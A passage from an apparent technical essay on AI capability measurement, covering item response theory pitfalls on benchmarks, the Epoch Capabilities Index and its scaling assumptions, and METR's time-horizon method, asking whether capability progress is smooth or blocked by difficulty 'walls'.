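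Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography* for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They tried six arrangements of underlying abilities and found leftover correlations under all of them. These correlations are therefore common in benchmarks, and someone has to read the items to find out whether they share an obstacle or just their wording.

That leaderboard also includes many near-copies, because people submitted fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A hundred versions of one model would look like a hundred separate models stuck at the same level.

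Question difficulties cluster on some tests simply because the questions are alike. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a standard deviation in difficulty of only 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 0.29 on HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues.

Forcing several abilities onto one scale can create another false cluster. Suppose a test mixes mathematics with questions about pictures, and most of the models can't read images. The picture questions will all land near the top of the scale, however much they differ in difficulty. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a single factor explained 47% of the variation in models' estimated abilities across eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Fitting one ability to all eight would therefore hide much of the variation between models.

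Sharma and colleagues report that one factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variation on Humanity's Last Exam. This is much weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems, because their formula uses item discriminations from a fit that already assumes a single ability, and with 428 items the result is high almost automatically. It would be about 97% even if every discrimination were only 0.3. They also found that subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers. This is better evidence against separate abilities in subjects such as physics and philosophy, but an obstacle could still affect some questions in every subject.

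A wrong answer key can make an easy question look impossible for good models. Hu and colleagues flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. Depending on which models they included, they flagged 4% to 8% of the competition math problems in MATH and 48% to 58% of the questions in GPQA. When they inspected some of the flagged questions, they found faults in the questions or the scoring.

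However, most of the flags on GPQA probably don't indicate faulty questions. Wu and Lo had already found sound questions on which results got worse before they got better. The share of items flagged also depends on which models are used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues flagged 4% of items with one family of models and 28% with a mixed group.

If a benchmark leaks into training data, the next generation of models may solve a large block of it from memory. Zhou and colleagues concluded that many of the items they studied were contaminated this way. Private questions of similar difficulty are a good check, because a real gain should carry over to them. *GIM* keeps 205 items private and describes a plan to review any model whose ability differs between the public and private items by more than two standard errors.

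Limits on computing power can stop a model on every long task at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budgets. Scores kept improving well past the usual budgets on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they also solved harder tasks. If an apparent wall disappears when models get ten times as many tokens, the evaluator's budget caused it.

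### Too few models, and the wrong mix of them

Most IRT software comes from educational testing, where thousands of people may take a test with a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks usually test far fewer models on far more questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how much this matters. They simulated tables of results under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They knew the true values behind each simulated table, so they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them across 18,000 simulation conditions.

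The classical methods were sometimes impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle them but gave unreliable estimates of item properties and model rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 models too few to recover item parameters well, and recommended that researchers check by simulating from their own fitted model. Many of the studies in this section used 30 models or fewer.

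The problem with non-normal abilities matters especially here because a wall would produce such a distribution, with one cluster of models below it and another beyond it. The estimates may therefore be least reliable when a wall exists. A researcher who simulates a wall should cluster the models' abilities in the same way instead of drawing them from a bell curve.

Small samples of models also make item difficulties appear to fall into bands. Under the Rasch model, if every model attempts every item once, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models solved it. With 29 models, the items that some but not all of them solved can have at most 28 different estimated difficulties. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports such bands in the pass rates of two safety benchmarks tested on 29 models. Someone looking for walls could easily mistake these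 bands for real clusters.

Discrimination estimates can be unreliable too. If an item happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests this by splitting its models into two halves, finding the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half, and checking the same items in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination. This rose to 68% with added assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values. Without such a correction, a table of discriminations could show many abrupt thresholds that would vanish with a different set of models.

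### The closest published evidence

So far, the evidence on whether difficulties are dense or clustered is only indirect. *Messier* (2026) fits a one-ability model to a large collection of results from AI agents, on tasks ranging from programming to office workflows. The estimated task difficulties form a single, nearly symmetric hump. This is only weak evidence for many small thresholds, because pooling benchmarks can hide clusters, just as averaging hides plateaus.

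Meng and colleagues come closer, although they ask whether progress has been even across difficulty levels, not whether the difficulties form clusters. They studied a set of mainly software tasks that people had been timed doing, and found that a single rising ability reproduces most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks. They also used LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 programming-contest problems labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated the abilities of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, held those abilities fixed, and checked whether newer models did better on the hard problems than their abilities predicted.

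Models released since September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, did better. The extra gain was about 0.40 units on the ability scale under the most conservative assumption, enough to raise the chance of solving a hard problem from roughly 18% to 25%. Models could make such a gain by getting past an obstacle that many hard problems share. But the gain grew over the period, which fits a single wall less well than a one-step jump would. Three difficulty labels are also too coarse to reveal clusters.

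The size of the effect also depends on the discrimination that Meng and colleagues assumed for the hard problems. When they tried to estimate the discriminations and the extra gain together, the gain came out positive or negative depending on where the calculation started.

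## Capability indexes and the problem of units

LiveCodeBench measures one skill, and most benchmarks stop being useful after a few years, when the best models get nearly everything right. To follow progress for longer, researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single number. The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models' ECI has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024. This seems to favour many small thresholds, though a few large walls could produce much the same line. It also isn't clear that a ten-point gain means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

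### How the index works

No single benchmark can compare all models. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. Two recent models might both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. But if enough models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, researchers can use their scores to work out how much harder the second test is and put both tests on one scale.

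The index uses the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in the place of an item:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope serves as the discrimination parameter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models must write working machine-learning code, with ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

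| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Researchers from the group and from Google DeepMind introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. From these they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, 253 numbers in all. (They fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.)

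The fit used no information about release dates or training compute. Even so, the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In 100 repeats of the analysis with random benchmarks left out, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

The published index uses different units, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart in the original study, so 0.55 of the original units is about 13 points on the published index. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

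In November 2026 the group switched to a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of one best estimate. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A week later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models had predicted. Extending the September trend line to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, but the comparison is rough because the line comes from the old version of the index.

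The new version has trouble with perfect scores because, under its formula, only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score 100%. Epoch AI therefore counts a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. A cut-off of 99% would put it 22 points above, and the 11-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the recent pace. The effect on a model's ECI should be smaller, since the ECI depends on all the model's scores. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of cut-off still matters.

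### Why walls could also produce a straight line

Each benchmark score is already an average over items, so the index can't show how difficulties are spread within a benchmark. Suppose an index includes the split test from earlier, with its steep items and its gap between 3 and 7, and models at five known capability levels take it. The last column shows the best-fitting logistic curve for their scores.

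| Capability | Actual score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 50% | 63% |
| 9 | 83% | 75% |

The plateau between 3 and 7 has become a gentle slope. The fitted scores have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 percentage points. This would normally be a warning, but the error in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is about the same, so the misfit wouldn't stand out. An analyst would probably conclude that the benchmark has a wide range of difficulties and somewhat noisy scores.

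The choice of benchmarks also helps keep the line smooth. Benchmark writers usually aim just beyond what current models can do, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists being unsaturated among the qualities the group looks for in a benchmark. The Bayesian version includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model can appear on the chart only if several tests of roughly the right difficulty already exist. The scale has many tests wherever there are models, but this may reflect the choices of test writers more than how the difficulties of real tasks are spread.

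The scale is much less reliable above the level of the best models, which is where any wall they haven't reached yet would be. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat bottom part of the curve. According to the original study, its fit probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

The straight line is evidence against an obstacle that stopped progress on nearly all benchmarks for a year or two, since that would have flattened the index. But walls that hold up separate skills at different times can easily average out to a straight line, as in the earlier example of four benchmarks.

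### Whether distances on the scale mean anything

To compare the widths of gaps, we need an *interval scale*, on which equal distances represent equal differences, as degrees Celsius do for differences in temperature. Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which records only the order. The runner in second place may have finished a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner.

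Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. People's impressions are a poor check on this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Many more models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which may have made that step feel gradual. The estimate for GPT-3 also rests on few benchmark scores.

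A straight line on the index becomes a curve in other units. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A steady gain of fourteen points a year would then mean that the time horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of about seven every year.

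A high score on a capability index is also different from usefulness at work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried six models on its own work tasks in November 2026. The six included the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, but none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

#### The link function sets the distances

A deeper objection is that benchmark scores don't determine the distances between models. The distances depend on the link function, a curve that the analyst has to assume. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. The table shows how far apart they are under three curves, with the distance between the first two models set to 1.

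| Step | Logistic curve | Straight line | Log-log curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.14 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.21 |

The log-log curve is an S-shape that rises abruptly from 0% and approaches 100% slowly. If the models came out a year apart, progress was steady when measured with the logistic curve, slowed when measured with the straight line and sped up when measured with the log-log curve.

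Using many overlapping benchmarks helps only if their curves all have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Benchmarks of different difficulty then constrain each other and together fix the distances. But that's a strong assumption about tests that different people wrote for different purposes. On the split test, for example, the real curve has a long flat section that no logistic curve can match.

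If we assume only that scores rise with capability, each benchmark can have its own curve and the distances are no longer fixed. For example, GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and GPT-5.2 Pro has one of about 155. Stretch that part of the scale tenfold, so that the two models are about 50 points apart, and redraw each benchmark's curve so that it rises a tenth as fast there. Every expected score is exactly the same as before. In general, if g is any function that always rises and f is a benchmark's curve, we can replace each capability C with g(C) and each curve with f(g⁻¹(·)), because

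f(g⁻¹(g(C))) = f(C)

The scores would fit a chart with an enormous gap after GPT-5 and a chart without one equally well. So the width of a gap has no meaning by itself, and only the order of the models and benchmarks is meaningful. Psychometricians can handle such data with methods like Mokken scaling, which assumes only that the chance of success rises with ability and does not measure distances.

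#### What survives a change of scale

Changing the link function seems to leave the broad trend unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank among all models also makes little difference overall, since ECI and rank have a correlation of about 0.97.

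This is a good defence of the claim that models have improved a great deal over several years. It doesn't help much with finding walls, because that requires comparing particular stretches of the scale, and the choice of curve affects those comparisons. Since the curves fit the scores almost equally well, we also can't use the scores to determine which curve is right. Ranks have a separate problem, because a company could turn one advance into ten steps by releasing ten slightly different models.

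It is better to measure a gap in something outside the test, such as calendar time, training compute, cost or the time people need for the same tasks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 set a record in March 2023 and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, almost a year later. From then until June 2026, the longest wait for a new record was about three and a half months. Stretching the test's scale wouldn't change these waits, because the release dates and the order of the models would stay the same.

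The year after GPT-4 might have been a wall, or one developer may have been so far ahead that the others needed a year to catch up. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so some model may have overtaken it sooner.

In the same data, the frontier took between about three and four and a half months to cross each five-point step on the index from 130 to 160. The relative spread of these six times is about 15%. By the earlier formula for random, independent obstacles, this would mean roughly forty obstacles in each step, which looks like strong support for small thresholds.

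But this argument has two weaknesses. Developers tend to release new models every few months whatever they have achieved, so the recorded waits between five-point marks are more regular than the actual crossings. The marks also depend on the logistic curve, and a different curve would move them and could make the waits much less even. Researchers could avoid the second problem by timing how long models take to get from one named task to another, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

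Training compute has a different drawback as a unit, because the amount needed to cross a given capability gap depends heavily on when developers cross it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50.

#### Difficulty set in advance

Instead of attaching an outside measure to an existing test, it is possible to write the test around one. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, did this with sequences that a model has to continue. One example begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the rule is to list Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. An item's difficulty, in bits, is

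Difficulty = cost of describing the rule, given the visible terms + log₂ (steps needed to apply it)

A small language model can be used to measure both the length of a rule's description and the number of steps needed to apply it. A description takes more bits if the model assigns it a lower probability, and the steps are the tokens the model processes to produce the continuation. If a rule takes 20 bits to describe and 1,024 steps to apply, its difficulty is 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30 bits. A systematic search through possible rules would need up to about 2³⁰ steps, roughly a billion, to find it. Researchers can only find an upper limit on the difficulty, because there might be a description that takes fewer bits and that nobody has thought of.

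Each extra bit doubles the search, so a 20-bit gap always means about a million times as much searching. The difficulty can also be known before any model has solved the item, which is impossible in ordinary IRT. When Hernández-Orallo gave the test to 12 models, they solved higher-bit items less often, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

The models' abilities on this test had a correlation of 0.76 with their ECI scores. This supports the ECI's ordering of the models, but 12 models are too few to show whether the distances between scores are right. The number of bits also depends on which language model calculates it. And whether something is a wall depends on the effort of building a model that can find the rule, which is different from the effort of searching for the rule.

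### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The index seems to have started rising faster in 2024. If it did, developers may have overcome an obstacle that had been slowing progress. The tests could also explain the apparent change.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a line with a single bend to the frontier and finds that the best place for the bend is April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The paper's own results make this only suggestive evidence of acceleration. The ratio of 1.95 is just short of the doubling it set as its threshold, and the method wrongly reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

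Epoch AI later estimated that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 after, and noted that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, so the April speedup seems too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

However, the group's September 2026 analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for other models rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the other, and rises by 14 points a year. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. If you extend the reasoning line backwards, the two lines meet in February 2024. An analysis that allows a bend but no jump will therefore tend to place the bend several months before the real change, so the April date isn't good evidence against reasoning models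 as the cause.

The rival explanation is that the tests changed. Many new benchmarks have appeared since 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strongest. Suppose models have two skills, broad knowledge and step-by-step reasoning. Both improve by 6 points a year until 2024, when reasoning speeds up to 14 and broad knowledge stays at 6. If the older tests measure broad knowledge and the newer ones measure reasoning, the index's growth will rise from 6 to 14 points a year, even though broad knowledge is still improving at its old rate.

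Benchmark slopes are consistent with this. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as you would expect if the newer ones measure the skill in which models differ most. The formula allows for steep slopes, so they needn't cause a false acceleration by themselves, but they do if the newer tests measure a different mix of skills or if the logistic curve is the wrong shape for some of them.

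METR's time horizon doesn't provide fully independent support for an acceleration, because its tasks come from several collections. About a quarter of the tasks are very short, and most of the rest are longer. If the longer tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, steady improvement will look faster once models have mastered the short tasks. The apparent acceleration comes at about that point.

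Epoch AI's April 2026 report found faster progress on three of four measures, and it offers a few ways to compare the explanations. One of those three measures was a mathematics index fitted to individual questions, each with its own discrimination, which removes the problem of averaging whole benchmarks. But the questions come from one benchmark older than 2024 and several newer, harder ones, so the mix of tests still changes along the scale.

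WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. This would be expected if changes in the tests explain the acceleration elsewhere, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and its mix of tasks stayed the same. Epoch AI points instead to WeirdML's unusual conditions. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on those conditions. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The WeirdML result fits both explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them.

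Reasoning models probably brought a real improvement, but mainly in certain skills. Even in the example with two skills, reasoning did improve faster. The extra gain that Meng and colleagues report on hard programming problems since September 2024 comes from a single benchmark, so a change in the mix of benchmarks can't explain it. But the evidence doesn't support a doubling in the pace of progress across all skills. Epoch AI gives a similar warning, because its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

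A cleaner test would give models from 2023 to 2026 the same set of questions, all written at one time. The questions should range widely in difficulty and include skills that are hard to check automatically. If the acceleration appeared there too, changes in the tests could not explain it.

### Replacing one ability with four

The mix of tests matters much more if one number can't describe everything a model can do, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains signs that it can't. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so a model might have an ECI of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

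No single scale of difficulty can correctly rank ARC-AGI and GPQA for both people and many AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

In August 2026, researchers tested the single scale by extending the index to four abilities and adding nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as extra test takers. Each benchmark has four weights, which set how much each ability counts towards the score. Leaving aside an allowance for guessing, the formula is

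Expected score = logistic(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − difficulty)

where the A's are abilities and the w's are weights. From the benchmarks with the purest weights, the researchers named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability, by about thirty times the margin of error. This is strong evidence against a single scale for humans and models together. For models alone the case is weaker, since the human results are where a single scale fails most clearly.

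The four abilities are less certain. The table of results was only 6% full, with about six scores for each test taker, and at first repeated runs of the same analysis settled on two different sets of abilities. All the runs agreed on one set only after the researchers added two assumptions. The first required the analysis to rate experts at least as high as less skilled people on every ability. The second favored results in which each new release in a model family was better than the last, by more if more time had passed. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

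The assumption about releases is reasonable for filling in missing scores, but it makes the results a poor guide to whether progress is smooth. If a model has few scores, the analysis will tend to place it on a steady path between its neighbours. A model family that made no progress for a year and then improved suddenly could appear to have improved gradually.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. A model that is very bad at long tasks can still get a high expected score if its scientific knowledge is good enough. At a wall, however, one missing skill may cause failure no matter how good the others are. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fit did not converge. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints, and its predictions were worse.

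## Evidence from software tasks timed on people

The time people need to complete a task measures its difficulty independently of benchmark scores, so rescaling those scores doesn't change it. METR bases its time horizon on this measure and publishes results for single tasks. Its data set is one of the few that might show a wall somewhere between software tasks that take people minutes and tasks that take them days, if one exists.

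### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with a set of software tasks that a program can mark automatically. In January 2026, it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The shortest tasks take about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks.

METR times software engineers on the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

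Each AI model then gets the same instructions and works on its own. It usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long it takes.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve for each AI model, which predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log human time)))

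The table shows the chances for a model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, roughly the slope that METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 94% |
| 6 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |
| 100 hours | 6% |

The chance of success falls slowly as tasks take people longer, over a 10,000-fold range of times. By the same formula, the 80% horizon at this slope is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

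METR finds the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reports that this gives a doubling time of about four months. METR doesn't use the release dates to fit the horizons themselves, so the method doesn't force the trend to be smooth.

### Human time in place of difficulty

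METR's formula is the item response formula with different labels.

| | Ordinary IRT | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Estimated from AI results | Log of the horizon, estimated from AI results |
| Difficulty | Estimated from AI results | Log of the human time, from people |
| Slope | One for each item | One for each AI model |

Measuring difficulty by human time is especially useful for finding walls because people can be timed even on tasks that no model has solved. Ordinary IRT estimates of those tasks' difficulty are close to guesswork. But using human time assumes that each doubling makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

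The shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizon, sometimes in odd ways. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's results to make it pass every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

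As a remedy, METR (2026) had already suggested a flexible curve that can take any shape as long as success never rises as tasks take people longer. METR tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI model, but these curves predicted left-out tasks no better than simpler methods did. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model. This is a Rasch model in which a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes people.

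### A nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a flexible curve that does predict better. They used METR's public results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, and replaced the log of human time with a curve, f, that can bend but never go down:

Difficulty for AI = f(log human time)

The function f converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. All 26 models share the same f, so there is much more data to determine its shape than if each model had its own. METR's method is the special case in which f is a straight line.

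They fitted two versions. The simpler one gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty. The fuller one, an IRT model, gives each task its own difficulty by adding two amounts to the value of f, one shared by the task's family and one specific to the task. In this version, two tasks that both take people 20 minutes can differ in how hard they are for AI.

To test the versions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each version on four of them, and predicted the results in the fifth, so no task was predicted from others in its family. They compared the predictions on 12 measures, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the families. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12. The straight line was a strong baseline because they used the form with a shared slope, which beats METR's published method on 11 of the 12.

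Much of the gain came from six AI models of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the margin of error was too wide to confirm any improvement, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincide. The result is well supported for the middle of the range but changes little for today's best models.

The shared curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

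It isn't clear why the curve flattens between 2 and 30 minutes. People may spend many of the extra minutes reading and typing, which add very little difficulty for an AI model. Errors in the human times would also make difficulty seem to depend less on task length, but they should flatten the whole curve unless the times in this range are especially inaccurate. The flattening could also be an accident of task selection, although that is less likely because the curve also works for task families it wasn't fitted to.

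### What flat and steep stretches do to a horizon

Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds one unit of difficulty, with two exceptions. Difficulty rises by only 0.4 units between 2 and 30 minutes, and by four units between 32 and 64 hours. Models' ability grows by two units a year throughout.

| Stretch of human time | Doublings | Rise in difficulty | Time for models to cross it |
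|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | 2 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 months |
| 30 minutes to 32 hours | 6 | 6 | 36 months |
| 32 to 64 hours | 1 | 4 | 24 months |
| 64 to 128 hours | 1 | 1 | 6 months |

Ability rises at the same rate throughout, and only the conversion from human time to difficulty changes. As a result, models cover a fifteenfold range of task lengths in about ten weeks, then later take two years to achieve a single doubling. Someone looking at a chart of horizons would probably mistake these changes in pace for a breakthrough and a wall.

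A complete wall would look like a steep stretch of the curve followed directly by a flat one, with a long wait before many tasks become solvable at about the same ability. In the flat stretch, many tasks become solvable together, but no long wait comes first. The steep stretch has a long wait, but no large group of tasks becomes solvable at the end of it. Models may be solving new tasks every month during that wait while the horizon barely moves, because the tasks between 32 and 64 hours are spread over four units of difficulty. In METR's data, the curve is close to a straight line on either side of the flat stretch, so there is no sign of a complete wall there.

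Nguyen and Fithian warn that doublings could become easier or harder for tasks longer than 30 hours. There is no reason in principle why the trend should stay straight, and the usual checks on a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal the bend. Forecasters who extend the doubling trend from tasks of hours to tasks of months assume, usually without saying so, that each doubling will be as hard as the last.

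The curve could also miss narrow walls within the measured range. From one second to 30 hours is almost 17 doublings, and Nguyen and Fithian's curve can change shape at only four points in that range. If those points were evenly spaced, each piece would cover about a tenfold range of human time and would mostly smooth over a steep stretch only one doubling wide. The near-straight line is therefore decent evidence against a broad wall tied to task length, such as one affecting all tasks from one hour to ten, but weaker evidence against a narrow one.

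METR's chart seems to track ability well. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their fuller version, and these matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The fuller version's own time horizons matched METR's less closely. Each model's position depends on its results on all the tasks, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's smooth trend is therefore better evidence of a steady rise in ability than of a steady rise in task length, although the steadiness in ability still depends on the assumed logistic curve.

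### When repeated runs agree

A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. The logistic curve is the same in both cases, but we can distinguish them by running the model repeatedly on the same task. The table gives the chance that eight independent runs will all succeed or all fail.

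| Chance of success on each run | Chance that all eight runs agree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 92% |

Nguyen and Fithian calculated how often a model's runs on a task should all agree if the runs were independent and the straight-line curve gave the right chance of success on each task. Under those assumptions, the runs would all agree about 60% of the time, but in METR's data they did so in 83% of cases. Mixed results were less than half as common as expected, at 17% instead of about 40%.

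So at the task length where an AI succeeds half the time, it is closer to always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest than the curve's gentle slope suggests. The slope comes largely from mixing tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI, which is the averaging effect described earlier, but within a single task length.

Showing that each task has a sharp threshold requires comparing different models, because one model's runs can all agree even when no such threshold exists. Suppose five models, ordered from weakest to strongest, attempt a task eight times each. The first and third fail every time, while the second, fourth and fifth always succeed. Each model's runs agree perfectly, but there is no single level of ability at which the task becomes solvable. Nguyen and Fithian partly anticipated this. Their fuller version gives each task its own difficulty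 and still allows for further correlation between runs of the same model on the same task, because one ability and one difficulty don't fully describe how a model and a task match up.

The agreement could also have more mundane causes. A faulty marking program might reject every correct answer, or the model might lack a tool that the task needs. The model might misread an ambiguous instruction the same way each time. The solution might have been in its training data, since about 15% of the tasks are public (though Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them). Or the model's outputs might vary so little that eight runs amount to one run repeated. Rewording the instructions and changing the tools between runs would help test for some of these causes. If the results then differed, the original agreement would have come at least partly from the test's set-up.

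The agreement is also not evidence for walls, because repeated runs contain no information about how thresholds are spread over the difficulty scale.

The agreement does affect how much anyone can learn from extra runs. If runs of the same model on the same task are correlated, n of them are worth only

Effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, eight runs give as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding tasks therefore gives much more information than repeating them. The correlation also makes retrying less useful. If every attempt at a one-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, allowing three attempts would raise the success rate from 50% to 87.5%. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, the success rate stays at 50%.

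### Estimating difficulty from AI results first

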